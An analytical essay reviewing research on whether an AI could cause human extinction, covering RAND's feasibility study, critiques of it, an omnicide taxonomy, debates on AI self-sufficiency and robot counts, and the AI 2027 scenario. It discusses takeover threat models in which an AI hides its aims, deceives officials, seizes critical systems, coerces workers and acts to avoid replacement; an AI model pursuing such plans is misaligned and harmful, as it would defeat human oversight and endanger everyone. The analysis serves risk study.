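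*General Introduction Part II*, from the European Holocaust research network EHRI, reports that up to 75% of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died under the German occupation. That is as many as 105,000 people, about 90 times the number on the Rotterdam list. Germany took control with relatively few deaths, and control then made mass murder possible. An AI takeover could follow the same order, so a low death toll at the start would be weak evidence that the survivors were safe.

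Even with that much power, the occupiers did not reach everyone. The share of Jews who died varied greatly between countries under German occupation, and was about a quarter in France and 40% in Belgium. Many survivors owed their lives to people who hid them, and Allied armies eventually ended the occupation. After a worldwide takeover, there would be no outside armies left to end it.

### Coups

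A coup may be a closer comparison than an invasion, because the plotters usually work inside the state. AI systems might be in a similar position once people had put them in charge of armies and ministries. Plotters have often succeeded. DeSilver (2017), in *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide*, reported 225 successful coups since the end of the Second World War in countries with more than 500,000 people.

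In *Will there be blood*, De Bruin (2019) gathered data on 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just over half killed nobody. Coups against military rulers were less violent than those against civilian dictators. De Bruin argues that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to keep it. If this carries over to AI, a system with an obvious advantage might need to kill very few people to take control.

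The deaths from a coup may come after it is over. After a failed coup in Indonesia in 1965, the army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people. But even very violent plotters want a country to rule, and an empty one would be no use to them.

### Species that people wiped out

Humans have also driven many species extinct without ever trying to rule them. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) examined every mammal species of at least 10 kg that disappeared from a continent or the whole world between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The severity of the losses depended strongly on the history of human settlement. The 2024 review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that in regions no earlier human species had reached, well-dated extinctions always came around or after the arrival of modern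 humans. Losses were milder in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside humans for much longer. The review concludes that people were hunting large animals at an unsustainable rate.

Some researchers give climate a larger role. North America lost at least 37 genera (groups of related species) of large animals, about 80% of the total. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021) found that these losses followed changes in climate rather than growth in human numbers.

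If hunting was the main cause of the extinctions, the hunters need not have intended them or even noticed them. Large animals breed slowly, so even slightly too much hunting is enough to wipe them out eventually. A population that shrinks by 1% a year loses only about a quarter of its members in 30 years. At that rate, today's human population of roughly 8 billion would disappear in about 2,300 years. An AI in control of the world could therefore cause human extinction without a massacre, for example by gradually taking over the land people need for food.

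More recent losses have mostly been side effects too. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists habitat destruction, pollution and overexploitation among the causes of today's loss of biodiversity, while disease contributed to only 3.7% of known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. A developer who drains a marsh usually has no wish to harm the frogs living there, and AI-run industry might likewise harm people without intending to.

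Deliberate extermination has had mixed results. People eradicated the smallpox virus, but rats have survived centuries of traps and poison in most places they live. Humans are as widespread as rats, though they breed much more slowly. Unlike mammoths, humans can also recognise a threat and organise against it.

### Humanity's record of survival

*Homo sapiens* has lived through ice ages, huge volcanic eruptions and countless epidemics. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to work out how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. They assumed a constant risk, μ, in which case the chance of surviving for t years is

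P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, μt would be about 14, and the chance of lasting this long would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore think it almost certain that the real risk is lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given humans a one in ten chance of lasting this long, so the real risk is probably below that as well, but with less certainty. Starting the record earlier gives lower limits:

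| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that would leave a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that would leave a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (fossils in Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (fossil in Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
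| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Only a species that survives long enough to invent science can do this calculation, so it will find that it has survived however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. If science depends on a single chance event, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits on yearly risk. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that reached science would have done so quickly, and would look back on a history much shorter than 200,000 years. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

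This is good evidence that nature alone is unlikely to end humanity soon. But it covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the whole period, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate leaves out how natural hazards might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

We can infer much less from a short record. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without ending humanity, but by the same formula, even a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35 would have left a one in ten chance of surviving that long. For AI able to transform society, there is no record. An asteroid also can't respond to what people do. If a few families survive an impact in a remote valley, the next asteroid is no more likely to land there, but an intelligent opponent could locate and attack them.

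The closest humans have come to facing a rival species was living alongside other kinds of human. Neanderthals made tools and hunted large animals, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their lands. Researchers still disagree about why, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. No society has faced an intelligent opponent that was not human, so the fact that conquerors seldom killed everyone offers only limited reassurance. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards in Mexico kept local elites in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The conquests make it plausible that a small group could take control of a much larger population, but those conquerors still needed people to grow their food and work in their mines.

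## Feasibility studies of killing every human

Past conquests are therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to kill everyone. A few researchers have studied that question directly. They take dangers people already understand, suppose an AI is trying to use them to cause human extinction, and work out who would survive.

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed feasibility study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) doubted the value of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. They instead tried to work out how it could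 happen. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as success.

No number of failed scenarios can prove a hypothesis like this, though one convincing scenario would refute it. The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and an AI might use something else. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that might well kill everyone does not refute it until somebody shows that it would.

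### Nuclear weapons

The team considered three ways that AI might bring about a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length. A government might include AI in the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. An AI might mislead the people in that chain with false messages about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might gain control of the weapons by breaking into computer systems.

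Starting a nuclear war is much easier than killing everyone with one. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them, or about one for every 12,500 square kilometres of the Earth's land, an area roughly the size of Connecticut. Vermeer added that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most flammable material, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

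ÓhÉigeartaigh's Cambridge review of extinction causes concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. It cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. That would still leave about 3 billion alive, and another team of modellers expects less smoke and a milder outcome. Some scholars even think groups of people would survive an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. But ÓhÉigeartaigh also concludes that nuclear war would leave people much less able to cope with whatever came next. RAND similarly warned that a population large enough to recover might still die out in a later disaster.

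### Pathogens and the number of survivors

The team could not reach a firm answer on pathogens. Vermeer wrote that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. But according to The Sociable, the report leaves open whether extinction is likely in this scenario. That depends largely on how many people would escape infection.

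The world has about 8.2 billion people. If *u* is the share of people the pathogen never reaches and *f* is the share of infected people who die, then

survivors = 8.2 billion × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *f*)]

| Share of people the pathogen reaches | Share of those people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 82.8 million |
| 99% | 100% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 100% | 820,000 |
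| 99.9999% | 100% | 8,200 |
| 99.99995% | 100% | 4,100 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If we take that to mean 4,100, a pathogen that kills 99.99% of all people would leave 200 times that number alive. One that kills everyone it infects but fails to infect 1% of people would leave 20,000 times that number. With that many people uninfected, raising the death rate among the infected from 99.99% to 100% would barely change the number of survivors.

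Where the survivors are matters as well as how many there are, because they have to find each other. If one person in 10,000 survives at random, a village of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing a survivor. A city of a million would have about 100, and some of them would probably die of hunger or injury before they met anyone. An island that the disease never reached would still have its families, nurses and fishing boats. A few thousand people there might have better prospects than a much larger number scattered across a continent.

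Isolated communities are therefore the main obstacle in RAND's pathogen scenario. Vermeer expects that people would inevitably cut themselves off when they saw a pandemic that could end the species, and isolation has worked on a small scale before. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and the islands recorded no deaths from the influenza that killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa.

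A pandemic also disrupts the flights and shipping that spread it, because they stop as people fall ill. The RAND team thought the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down too. The AI would then have to find and kill the remaining groups of people while its power supply was failing.

An AI could combine several methods, and the RAND report suggests that a capable attacker probably would. If two methods each missed 1% of people and the misses were unrelated, 0.01% of people, or 820,000, would escape both. A third such method would leave 8,200. But the misses would probably be related. A remote island is hard to infect and an unlikely target for a missile, so many of the same people might escape every attack.

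ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. For engineered pathogens, the review cites widely differing estimates. One judges the likelihood "extremely low" but not zero, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the coming century, which critics have called too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks pathogens may be most plausible as a cause of extinction when combined with other dangers, but that total extinction is "a very high bar" even then.

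### Heating the planet

The team's most worrying result concerned greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team did not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to places that were still habitable, even the poles.

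Isolation would not protect people from a hotter planet. An Antarctic base would warm along with everywhere else, even if nobody knew it was there. People might survive for a while in cooled shelters, but they would also have to grow their food inside.

The team kept their hypothesis because they could not see what role AI would play. This is a weak defence if the AI is transformative, because an AI that ran much of the world's chemical industry would have an obvious one.

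Production on this scale would be hard to hide, which is a better reason for doubt. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The quantity in RAND's scenario is more than 10,000 times that increase. But air monitoring can only detect gas that has already escaped, so to prevent the release, people would have to notice the factories or their supplies first.

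The Cambridge review offers little evidence for or against this result because it covers climate change caused by ordinary human activity. It cites Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, who both judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, and other researchers who say the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". The review supports RAND's conclusion about carbon dioxide, but RAND's claim about stronger gases rests mainly on the team's own analysis.

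### RAND's four requirements

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the aim of causing it;
2. control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to continue without humans.

Vermeer wrote that an AI without all four would fail. He also thought someone could plausibly create an AI that had them all, perhaps by accident.

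Requiring an aim of killing everyone is reasonable for the scenarios the team studied, since nobody is likely to make hundreds of megatons of a powerful greenhouse gas by accident. But machine industry that grew fast enough to ruin the environment would need no such aim. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar danger, in which a highly capable AI might alter the Earth on a large scale for some other purpose and be indifferent to whether people survived. The aim could also come from a human who instructed the AI.

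How much an AI would have to persuade people depends on what they already let it control. An AI that had to talk a company into building a chemical plant would need to be very convincing, whereas one that already ran the company's plants would mainly need to avoid attention.

The ability to continue without humans seems unnecessary in the heating scenario. RAND requires it because the AI would have to act further after society began to collapse. But once the gases were in the air, the planet would keep warming even if every computer stopped. The Sociable's account of the minimum abilities for this scenario lists only large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction.

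Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions and evading oversight. It would also need more access to real-world systems and more ability to resist shutdown. Some of these gaps could close without any new invention, because companies decide how much access to give their AI.

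### Taking control first

In RAND's scenarios, people can still hide, organise and fight back while the AI tries to kill them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objected that this gets the order wrong, because an AI could take control first. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Dutch, for example, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam. An AI could also win control without killing everyone, perhaps with the help of propaganda and hired workers. If it then wanted people gone, it could use any means and take as long as it liked.

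The Observatory has a good point about the arithmetic. The table of survivors describes a single attack, whereas an AI in control of the world could keep going. If it found and killed half of the remaining people each year, 82 million survivors would be reduced to one in about 27 years. The last groups would probably be the hardest to find, so the search might take far longer. But an AI that nobody could challenge would have the time, and past genocides needed no advanced technology once the killers were in control.

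The objection still assumes that the AI has already taken control. The Observatory argued that taking control is much easier than killing everyone directly. It surely requires far fewer deaths, but it is less obvious that an AI could overpower every government. The Observatory's argument makes RAND's results much less reassuring about a world that AI already controls, but it gives no reason to think such a world is more likely.

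The Observatory also complained that the team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It thought the team was trying to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives this complaint some support, since it says technologies nobody has developed yet "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk" of extinction.

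RAND's results cover only dangers that people understand, so they cannot support the general claim that humans are too numerous and spread out for AI to kill. Those dangers were a sensible place to start, and a defender of RAND could fairly ask for an example of any other, because nobody can test a method that nobody has described.

### Time to respond

RAND also found that the threats it studied would unfold slowly enough for people to respond. If this is right, it gives strong reason for hope before an AI takes control, but almost none afterwards. If an AI controlled the armies and factories, people might watch the planet heat up for decades without being able to stop it.

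To prevent a takeover, people would have to work out what was happening and have some way of stopping it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on four runs of a RAND exercise that tested this. Participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else, so identifying the attacker quickly became essential. Many thought current capabilities would not be enough. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because the AI had already spread so widely.

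An exercise like this shows how informed people reason under pressure, but the outcome depends heavily on the scenario they are given. In this one, the AI had spread through computer systems around the world before anyone met to discuss it. A cyberattack is also much faster than building chemical plants, so the exercise doesn't refute RAND's finding about slower threats. It does suggest that officials could waste much of the available time arguing about who was to blame.

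Vermeer later examined what a government could do about an AI that had already spread worldwide. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice:

- using nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground;
- shutting down the internet;
- releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

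He concluded that none was likely to be reliable. The explosions might do more harm to people than to the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. The internet has too many independent routes to shut down completely, and people rely on it for essential services. A hunter AI might itself get out of control.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because he was looking for options that could work worldwide. Local measures might be enough if people acted while the AI was still running in only a few places. His results therefore suggest that time to respond is most useful before the AI has spread. Vermeer similarly put the most weight on preventing the situation from arising.

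### Who would intend the killing

The claim that AI could end the species "if it chose to" concerns an AI that decides to do so. AI might also contribute to mass killing that humans intend, or that nobody intends. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intends the deaths. It includes a fictional scenario for each category.

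| Who intends to kill | What happens in the scenario | How far the killing goes |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Robots gain legal rights and outnumber people as workers and voters. Solar panels and other equipment for machines replace farmland, and people starve. | Most of the remaining people die |
| States | Governments program drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses a line. Each attack triggers others until the whole world is at war. | Almost everyone dies |
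| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments. One company releases pathogens and tries to bargain with a vaccine that only it has. | Most people die |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | Most or all people die |
| AI | Two AI systems take power with the help of human supporters and later decide to use all living things as raw material. | The AIs begin exterminating the survivors |

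Critch and Tsimerman call the five categories exhaustive. An event that fits more than one goes under the earliest in the list. They count a killing as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims, so a war between states that escalates out of control belongs under "states".

A complete list of categories covers every omnicide but does not show that any omnicide is possible. The scenarios include dates and plot turns, and such detail can make a story feel more likely even though each added event makes it less likely. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenarios as possibilities to avoid rather than as forecasts. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, so even a complete list of omnicides does not cover every way the species could end.

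The taxonomy helps show how much of the subject RAND covered. Vermeer and his colleagues found that extinction was not plausible in their three scenarios unless some actor intended it. They did not study Critch and Tsimerman's unintended scenario, in which people lose the land they need for food, so that scenario does not contradict their finding. It would, however, require people to lose political power gradually and fail to protect their food supply while they still could.

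The distinction between "almost everyone" and "everyone" also matters here. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an account of extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. In the scenarios about states and institutions, nobody searches for the last survivors. If 99% of people died, 82 million would be left, and many of them would probably be in remote places, where they would be hardest to kill.

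Only the scenario in which AI intends the killing describes a continuing effort to exterminate the survivors. In it, the two AI systems win a world war alongside human allies, and the survivors live pleasant lives under their rule while the AIs secretly build a robot economy that can run without human workers. The AIs start killing the survivors only when that economy is ready.

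## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. Data centres get their electricity from power stations that people operate, many of which burn fuel that people extract and deliver. Backup generators often have enough diesel for only a day or two. Some dams and solar farms would keep producing power for longer, but with nobody to balance supply and demand or repair fallen lines, the grid would probably fail within days or weeks.

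The chips would last longer than the power supply. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, lasts about five to seven years. Making a replacement requires a supply chain that runs through many countries, and only a few companies can do each step. Much of their expertise is unwritten. Engineers learn it on the job from other engineers, and organisations that have tried to copy it have found it difficult.

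An AI without people would therefore have days or weeks to secure electricity. If it managed that, it would have several years to learn to make chips, and it could extend that time by running fewer chips and keeping them cool.

### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

AI Impacts argues from these facts that murdering all humans would be "suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). It was replying to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". If that happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably lose too. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it has a strong reason to keep people alive until machines can do their work. RAND's study similarly treated an AI's ability to keep running without humans as a requirement for extinction.

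AI Impacts considers several objections. The AI might work out how to do everything by itself, but without practice it could not be sure it had succeeded. Most people are physically able to assemble a lithography machine, but hardly any know how. The AI could practise first, but people could notice it making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its aims. It might also force or persuade skilled workers to serve it until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts accepts that this could work, but the AI would need cooperation from people all over the world, which seems much harder to get than cooperation from a small group it had chosen.

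An AI might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. But some people kill others and then themselves, so AI Impacts still thinks the danger is worth considering.

The argument assumes that the AI can safely wait. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might prefer a small chance of surviving without people to no chance.

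One commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but complained that AI Impacts had not tried to "think from the AI's perspective" and had missed "obvious partial mitigations". An AI trying to survive would not have to rebuild today's economy. Suppose everyone died while an AI as able as a brilliant engineer was running on a single chip, with its own solar panel, some batteries and two robots. It could run without the grid, since solar panels can work for 30 years, and the robots could collect more panels and chips from empty houses and data centres. Each extra chip would run another copy of the AI, and the robots could build more robots from scrap. Eventually the AI might make new chips with slow, simple machines that no company would use today because they produce too little. This could take decades, but nobody would be left to interrupt it.

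For this to work, a very capable AI would have to fit on very little hardware, and robots would have to build other robots without help. Neither is true yet. The suicide argument is therefore strong for an AI that attacked now, and it will get weaker as robots improve and capable models need fewer chips.

### What a self-sufficient AI population needs

AI would no longer depend on people if there were a self-sufficient AI population, one that could go on copying itself after every human had died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) lists what these AIs would have to do and says that today's AIs clearly can't do it.

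Just to stay switched on, AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything they run on, including the power supply and the buildings around the chips. With hardware like today's, they would need many robots to do this. To make more copies of themselves, they could at first write more efficient software, so that the same chips could run more AIs. When those gains ran out, they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power plants for the finished chips.

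Cotra also requires growth to continue until it reaches physical limits. The AIs would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. This would take science that humans have not yet done.

An AI could outlive humanity with much less than Cotra's definition requires. If it kept a few thousand chips working for as long as its goals required, it would not matter if its population stopped growing. The definition is useful for forecasting because it is hard to meet by accident, but an AI might be able to do without people safely some time before it met the definition.

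Cotra accepts that AIs might have all the necessary skills while people still built and maintained the power plants, but she doubts this would last more than a couple of years. Chip and AI companies adopt new technology quickly and don't face the rules that govern consumer products. An AI company whose suppliers were slow to automate could take over the work itself. She also expects a confusing period in which AIs do most of the research, robots do most of the physical work, and nobody knows how hard the remaining people would be to replace.

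In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she would expect AI to carry on, probably for centuries. Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reported that by March she had written that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, because her predictions for the year were already starting to come true. That is some reason to take her short timeline seriously, though faster progress in software is weaker evidence about making motors and running mines.

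### Cotra and Lee on how long it would take

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects a much longer wait. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20%.

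Lee based this partly on his reporting about delivery robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects they need too much repair and human attention to make much profit. He sees a similar delay in driverless taxis, where the technology now works but a company still has to build cars and get permission to run them. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot as good as a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

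Cotra replied that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist. She thinks they are not very useful mainly because of their "brains", which AI companies are improving quickly. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful almost immediately.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also far behind. A robot can dance, which is hard for people, but it may crush something it tries to pick up. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors good enough to record what hands feel, so they can't collect that data to train robots. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, as driverless cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots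 with poor hands could still do a lot if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

Durability may be harder to work around. Lee described a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Cotra suggested that AI might eventually skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out, but he thought it might take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so its cost and speed are hard to estimate.

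Lee and Cotra also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest through reading and trial and error. Her first point doesn't apply if AIs had never done the jobs before the workers vanished. That possibility matters for a sudden attack, but less for an AI that waited until people had handed over the factories.

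Lee was not convinced that automating those factories would be so profitable. He assumed that machines already do most of the routine work, so replacing the remaining people would save their wages without making a factory much faster. Cotra and Collier pointed to the shortage of chips. If robots could do the work that now needs scarce experts, companies could open many more factories. This seems a good reason to expect chipmakers to automate, but it is weaker for the thousands of businesses that supply them with ordinary parts. Cotra answered that robots with general skills will spread to all these businesses, so nobody will have to design a special machine for each job.

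Lee expects companies to automate most of a job and leave the rest to people, because that is cheaper than automating all of it. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95 to 99% of the work while a person brings the parts and fixes breakdowns. Production could grow enormously this way, but every factory would stop if the people left, so a highly automated economy can still be far from self-sufficient.

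### Counting robots

Cotra and Lee agreed to watch the number of humanoid robots. Lee said a rapid rise, even in mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong.

The market research company Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them between July and September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Shipments in the first half of the year were nearly four times those of the same period in 2025, so they were doubling about every six months.

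Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of another industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000. Part of the difference may come from what people count as a humanoid. The manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled robots from its production total of about 18,000 (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

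A twofold disagreement matters less than it seems to, because while output keeps doubling, it shifts any date by only one doubling. The total number of robots after *n* doubling periods is

total = output in the first period × (2^n − 1)

Take a factory system that makes 10,000 robots in its first year and doubles its output every year. After 13 years it has made about 82 million, and it passes 100 million in the 14th year. If output doubles every six months instead, it makes 5,000 in the first half-year and passes 100 million after a little over seven years. Starting from 50,000 a year, which is closer to the rate in late 2026, saves only a few years:

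| Output at the start | Output doubles every | Time to make 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 12 months | About 14 years |
| 10,000 a year | 6 months | About 7 years |
| 50,000 a year | 12 months | About 11 years |
| 50,000 a year | 6 months | About 6 years |

These dates look much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's. But in every row, factories would eventually make roughly as many robots a year as the world now makes cars and trucks, and growth usually slows long before an industry gets that big.

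Breakdowns change the answer too, because only working robots count. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts one year, half of all the robots ever made are still working, and the fleet reaches 100 million only a year later than the table suggests. If each robot lasts a week, about one in 75 is still working, which adds about six years. Keeping the fleet at 100 million afterwards is the bigger problem:

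| Life of a robot | Share of all robots still working while output doubles yearly | Replacements a year to keep 100 million working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99.9% | 10 million |
| 1 year | 50% | 100 million |
| 1 month | About 6% | 1.2 billion |
| 1 week | About 1.3% | 5.2 billion |

Robots could also repair each other. If a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and the repair takes another robot 10 hours, a tenth of all robot work goes into repairs. At 50 hours per repair, the share is half, and at 100 hours the robots can do nothing except repair each other, however many there are. Repairs also use spare parts, which other robots have to make.

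Shipment figures don't show how long the robots last or how well they work. The manufacturer AgiBot, which had made 20,000 by September, told Global Times that building a working prototype and keeping robots maintained over the long term are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Most of the robots have undemanding jobs. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and education, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturing and logistics together received only about 4,000 robots worldwide. Most of the growth in the following quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. By Lee's own test this growth counts against him,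 but so far it is little evidence of whether robots could run a mine.

Nobody knows how many robots AI would need to keep itself running without people. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. A robot working around the clock could do the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, so ten million very good robots might replace 40 million workers. Specialised machines could reduce the number of robots further. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, record how many people each part needs, and track how the total falls.

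### Ruling while people do the work

An AI that can't survive without people might still be able to rule them. In the debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that workers might wear cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do at each step. The workers would not need to be specialists, because the AI would supply the expertise.

Lee thought this would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, although he hoped nobody would put up with it. Cotra found it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work with only thousands of people to help them. Lee thought it would take more like tens of millions of people, because the jobs are so spread out. If an AI economy needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't.

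If an AI economy depended on tens of millions of people around the world, they could bring it down by refusing to work, and it would be hard to force all of them. A few thousand workers would have much less power, and Cotra worries that an AI could find that many by threatening some and recruiting others who were willing.

An AI that depended on human workers would not necessarily need to keep most people alive. If it needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6% of humanity. Those workers would need food, medicine and probably their families, so the AI would have to keep more people than that alive, though perhaps still a minority. However, as long as it needed even a few thousand workers, it could not keep running if humans went extinct.

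### The order of events in AI 2027

The well-known scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) puts these conditions in order. In it, AI systems at a fictional American company called OpenBrain take over the company's research and become superintelligent by December 2027. In the "race" ending, officials see signs that the AI is working against them but continue because China is only a few months behind.

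At the end of 2027 the AI could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. Instead of taking that risk, it gives government officials excellent advice, and they come to rely on it. The scenario calls this the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. By the middle of 2028 the AI has almost complete autonomy, and the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations.

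In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States uses the AI to industrialise quickly and build robots, and the AI kills everyone only after there are enough robots. The killing happens in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lose control. By then, factories and solar panels cover prairies and icecaps.

This sequence avoids the problem that AI Impacts described. The AI can openly practise every skill it needs, because people want the factories and ask it to run them. AI Impacts was right that such preparations would be easy to see, but seeing them helps only if people regard them as a threat and can still stop them.

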